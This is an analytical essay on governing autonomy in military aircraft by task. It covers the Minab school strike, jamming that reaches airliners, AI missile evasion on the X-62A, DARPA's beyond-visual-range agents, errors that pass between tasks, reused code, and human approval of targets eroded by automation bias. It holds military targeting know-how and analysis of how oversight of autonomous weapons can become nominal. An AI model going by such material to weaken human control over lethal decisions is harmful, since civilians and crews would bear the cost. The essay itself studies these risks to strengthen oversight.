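An unarmed surveillance drone is outside the directive, and a mistake in its records harms nobody until someone uses them. The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when someone acts on bad information. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL, says US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored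 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a claim from three of CNN's sources that officials had ignored, for "expediency", repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of an attacker's legal duty to take all feasible precautions. The findings are preliminary and come from unnamed sources. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released the results of its investigation, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

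None of these reports involves an unmanned aircraft, but such aircraft supply the same kind of records. The information about the site may well have been right when it was first entered. Once it reached a strike list, the stakes were higher and it needed to be checked to the standard required for a strike. If the sources are right, the software prompted officials to make that check but let them continue without it. A stricter design would remove the target from the list until a named person had compared it with a recent image.

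### Jamming that reaches an airliner

Jamming ends when the transmitter is switched off, but until then it reaches beyond the battlefield. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer with four times the power reaches twice as far and covers four times the area. A jammer flying at 9 km has a line of sight of nearly 400 km to the ground, and more to an airliner. If it disrupts satellite navigation, the airliner's crew can normally fall back on inertial sensors and ground beacons. Losing satellite navigation is more dangerous for an aircraft descending through cloud among mountains. The jammer's operator can often tell whether the enemy radar has lost its target, but may never learn that the jamming affected an airliner.

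The rules on jamming are limited. Jamming can fall under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and an earlier version of the directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. Both versions tie the exemption to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, the 2013 text of that separate directive doesn't apply to electronic warfare.

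A program that chose its own signals to jam might therefore skip the senior review and also fall outside the rules that the exemption cites, though other rules on electronic warfare would still apply. The exemption depends on the intended target, so it does not account for unintended effects, such as an airliner losing track of its position. When a jammer can reach civil traffic, planners need to limit its power, frequencies, area and duration before take-off, much as they would for a weapon that searches an area.

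### A route that decides who gets shot at

Choosing a route is normally part of flying, but when a fighter and a drone approach an air-defence site together, the route also determines which of them the missiles are more likely to hit. In this hypothetical example, mission software picks the plan with the lower expected cost, valuing the drone at $30 million and the fighter at $100 million.

| Plan | Chance of losing the drone | Chance of losing the fighter | Expected cost |
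|---|---|---|---|
| Drone leads | 30% | 1% | $10 million |
| Drone holds back | 2% | 6% | $6.6 million |

The software keeps the drone back because nobody gave the software a value for the pilot, and this choice makes the pilot six times as likely to be shot down. Any value above $68 million would reverse it. A fixed limit on the risk to the fighter, applied before the software compares costs, would be easier to understand and defend than a dollar value. With either method, someone decides how much danger a pilot should face by choosing what looks like a navigation setting. A commander should make that decision, and the pilot should know what was decided.

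### An evasive turn towards a wingman

A missile warning leaves no time for a person to approve the aircraft's response. In 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to evade missiles. The training took hours and used billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The team then flew the agents on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfight tests. In one flight, the aircraft received a simulated missile warning and took evasive action without any input from the pilot (Defense One, 2026).

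These accounts describe a single aircraft. With a wingman alongside, the best turn away from the missile might lead into the wingman. A level turn at 7 g accelerates a jet sideways at about 68 metres per second squared, which moves it roughly 34 metres in one second, 136 in two and 306 in three. A wingman flying parallel to the jet's original course, 300 metres to that side, has about three seconds to get out of the way.

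A monitor that enforces a minimum separation would block this turn, and the missile might then hit. The right response depends on who is on board. An unmanned jet should try a different turn and, if none is available, accept the hit rather than endanger a crewed wingman. Engineers can write that rule in advance, as they can for a breakaway from a crewed tanker, but they have to treat missile evasion and collision avoidance as one problem, even if separate teams wrote the software.

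### Air combat beyond visual range

In a dogfight, flying and aiming are nearly the same act. A fighter's gun points where its nose points, so software that turns the jet also aims the gun. The connection is weaker with missiles, but the jet's speed, height and direction at launch still affect how far the missile can fly.

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's AI Reinforcements programme (AIR) is moving to fights beyond visual range, where each side must use sensors to find and identify the other. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown the first of several F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit requires no changes to the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

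Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had worked with "perfect" information. The new agents have to use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet and make decisions with the same incomplete information as human pilots. They will start with dogfights, then fight one against one at increasing distances, then two against two, and then four against four. A new pilot may need one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat.

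The agents will also face electronic warfare and use simulated missiles. DARPA's *AIR* lists working sensors, larger fights, uncertain knowledge and deception among the problems earlier research avoided. In the July announcement, Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

The X-62A has also begun to use real sensor data. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to fly into position for an intercept. Bailey (2026) confirms in *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* that a pilot was flying the T-38. The agent did this 27 times over eight flights. Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but doesn't give the number of attempts. Even if there were only 27, the true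 failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

When an agent uses sensor data to fly the jet, a recognition error also becomes a flying error. An agent that mistakes an airliner for an enemy fighter may fly an intercept against it, which could frighten the airliner's crew into a dangerous turn or look like an attack to another government. A rule that a person must approve every missile shot wouldn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't requested permission to fire. The rules would need to require approval before the agent commits to the intercept.

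In a four-against-four fight, a pilot may not have time to approve each intercept. For missile shots, Directive 3000.09 lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, without choosing each aircraft in it. A general type of aircraft doesn't count as a group. An operator could approve intercepts in the same way, but this would again depend on the software recognising which aircraft belong to the group.

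### The argument for governing by task

In all five cases, a task's stakes change or the task merges with another during a sortie, and the argument for governing by task has to allow for this. That argument depends on four assumptions: engineers can automate one task without automating the rest, errors do more harm or are harder to undo in some tasks than in others, evidence about one task is of little use in judging another, and officials can tell which task a piece of software is doing. If all four are true, each task should have its own level of automation, its own evidence and its own approval, according to its stakes in the setting where it will be used.

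Dividing autonomy by task lets an air force adopt useful automation before the hardest task is solved. If the US Air Force had required a person to approve every action that could kill someone, the F-16's automatic pull-up couldn't have saved the unconscious pilot in Arizona. The opposite mistake is to approve the whole aircraft because it flies well. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but those hours provide no evidence about choosing targets.

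Testing is also expensive. Suppose a programme can afford 6,000 independent trials. If it divides them evenly among six tasks, each task gets 1,000, and if there are no failures, the results support a failure rate of no more than about 0.3% for each. If it instead gives 3,000 to each of the two tasks with the highest stakes, results without failures support a limit of 0.1% for both, but the programme must rely on design analysis and earlier records for the other four.

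Nobody seems to hold the argument in exactly this form, but several people and organisations hold parts of it. Parasuraman and colleagues assign automation to functions and stages, and the Defense Science Board rejected assigning levels of autonomy to whole vehicles. The ICRC singles out selecting and attacking targets. The U.S. Department of Defense describes its directive as a policy on "functions in weapon systems", yet its senior officials approve a whole weapon, including how people will use it. The expert at the ICRC's 2016 meeting who attributed autonomy to the complete weapon system would probably prefer approval of the whole weapon, for the reasons given in the objections below.

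### Errors that pass between tasks

Two programs can pass their own tests and still fail together. Imagine recognition software that is right 95% of the time when it sees vehicles from the side. New route software flies the aircraft almost directly overhead on one pass in five, to stay out of a radar's view. If the recognition software is right only 25% of the time from there, as in the Air Force test from an unfamiliar angle, its overall accuracy becomes

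0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%.

The route team improved the aircraft's chances of survival, and the recognition team changed nothing, so neither has an obvious reason to repeat its tests.

The best reply is to test the actual route software, sensors, recognition program, data link and operator together. The directive goes some way towards this. Under it, changes to a weapon's "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one operating state to another (from patrol to attack, for instance), may require new operational testing of the whole system. Trevithick noted that Exercise Emerald Flag offered a chance to watch the CCAs work with crewed aircraft.

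The Pentagon also promises more such testing for its new autonomous systems, which "will not be declared ready on paper", according to a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter says the military will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. That should expose software that works only in a laboratory, but it could also reward a system that hits many targets quickly, unless somebody records what each target really was.

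End-to-end tests can't replace tests of each task, because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Six tasks with five conditions each need 30 separate tests, but the conditions can combine in 5⁶, or 15,625, ways. Testers therefore have to pick the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as those where two tasks share a sensor or need the same operator at once. Under this reply, most of the evidence would still be gathered task by task, but the final approval would not be divided that way.

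### Software that gets a new job

Approving software for one task also means little if it is later used for another. A program that keeps a camera centred on a refuelling basket could, with some retraining, keep a drone centred on a vehicle. The receiver backs away if the program loses the basket, but a drone may kill the people inside the wrong vehicle if the program switches to it.

A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect on 8 September makes "Default to Enterprise Reuse" a basic principle and tells departments to share code they have paid for, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Some classified and national security software is exempt, so it is unclear how much of the instruction applies to combat aircraft. There are good reasons to reuse code, since old code with a long record may be safer than new code, but that record comes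 from the task the code was previously used for.

DARPA's air-combat agents face a similar change. After the AIR flights, the plan is to move them from F-16s with a pilot aboard to the CCA programme. CCA aircraft will have no pilot aboard to switch an agent off, and will turn and accelerate differently from an F-16. The F-16 flights will be useful evidence about an agent's tactics but much weaker evidence about its safety in the new jet.

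Defenders of governing by task can reply that officials should approve a use rather than a program, and that the approval should end when the use changes. The directive already takes this approach to autonomous weapons that have passed senior review, requiring a new review if they change substantially. Commanders also need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

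This protection doesn't cover software that only advises, nobody has defined "substantially", and the waiver for urgent need still applies. Human Rights Watch has asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which would at least let outsiders see how often officials treat a change as minor.

Someone also has to notice that the use has changed. The September instruction requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets involved. A similar record of approved uses, covering sensors, viewing angles and target types, would let an official compare a new use with the approved ones. Monitoring after fielding would catch changes that nobody reported, but Eisner found that three of the ten project officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether there would be any monitoring.

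### An approval with little left to decide

Governing autonomy by task can leave a person in charge of the last step while software controls every step before it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon may leave the operator only the task of selecting targets.

In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Both arrangements could meet their stated aim and still leave the person very little to judge.

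For example, software might examine 1,000 objects, discard 990, rank the other 10 and show the operator the first, with a weapon already matched to it. Each step looks low-stakes on its own because none of them releases a weapon. The operator then approves or rejects an attack on that object without seeing the other 999, and automation bias makes approval more likely.

Approving an aircraft's proposals is also a task, and it needs evidence like the others. Trainers can plant wrong proposals in exercises and count how many the operators reject. If operators caught all of thirty planted errors, that would support a miss rate of no more than about 10% under those conditions. Without planted errors, an operator who sees one wrong proposal in a hundred gets little practice at rejecting them, and nobody can tell how reliably that operator does it. The exercises need realistic time pressure and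 as many aircraft to supervise as in real operations, or the results will overstate how well operators perform.

If the operators miss too many of the software's errors, the air force can give some of the earlier work back to people. An analyst could search a sample of the images that the software discarded, or the operator could label the object before seeing the software's label. Both take time, which reduces the number of aircraft one person can supervise. If there isn't time for either, the software is in practice nearly choosing the targets itself, and the air force should test and approve it on that basis.
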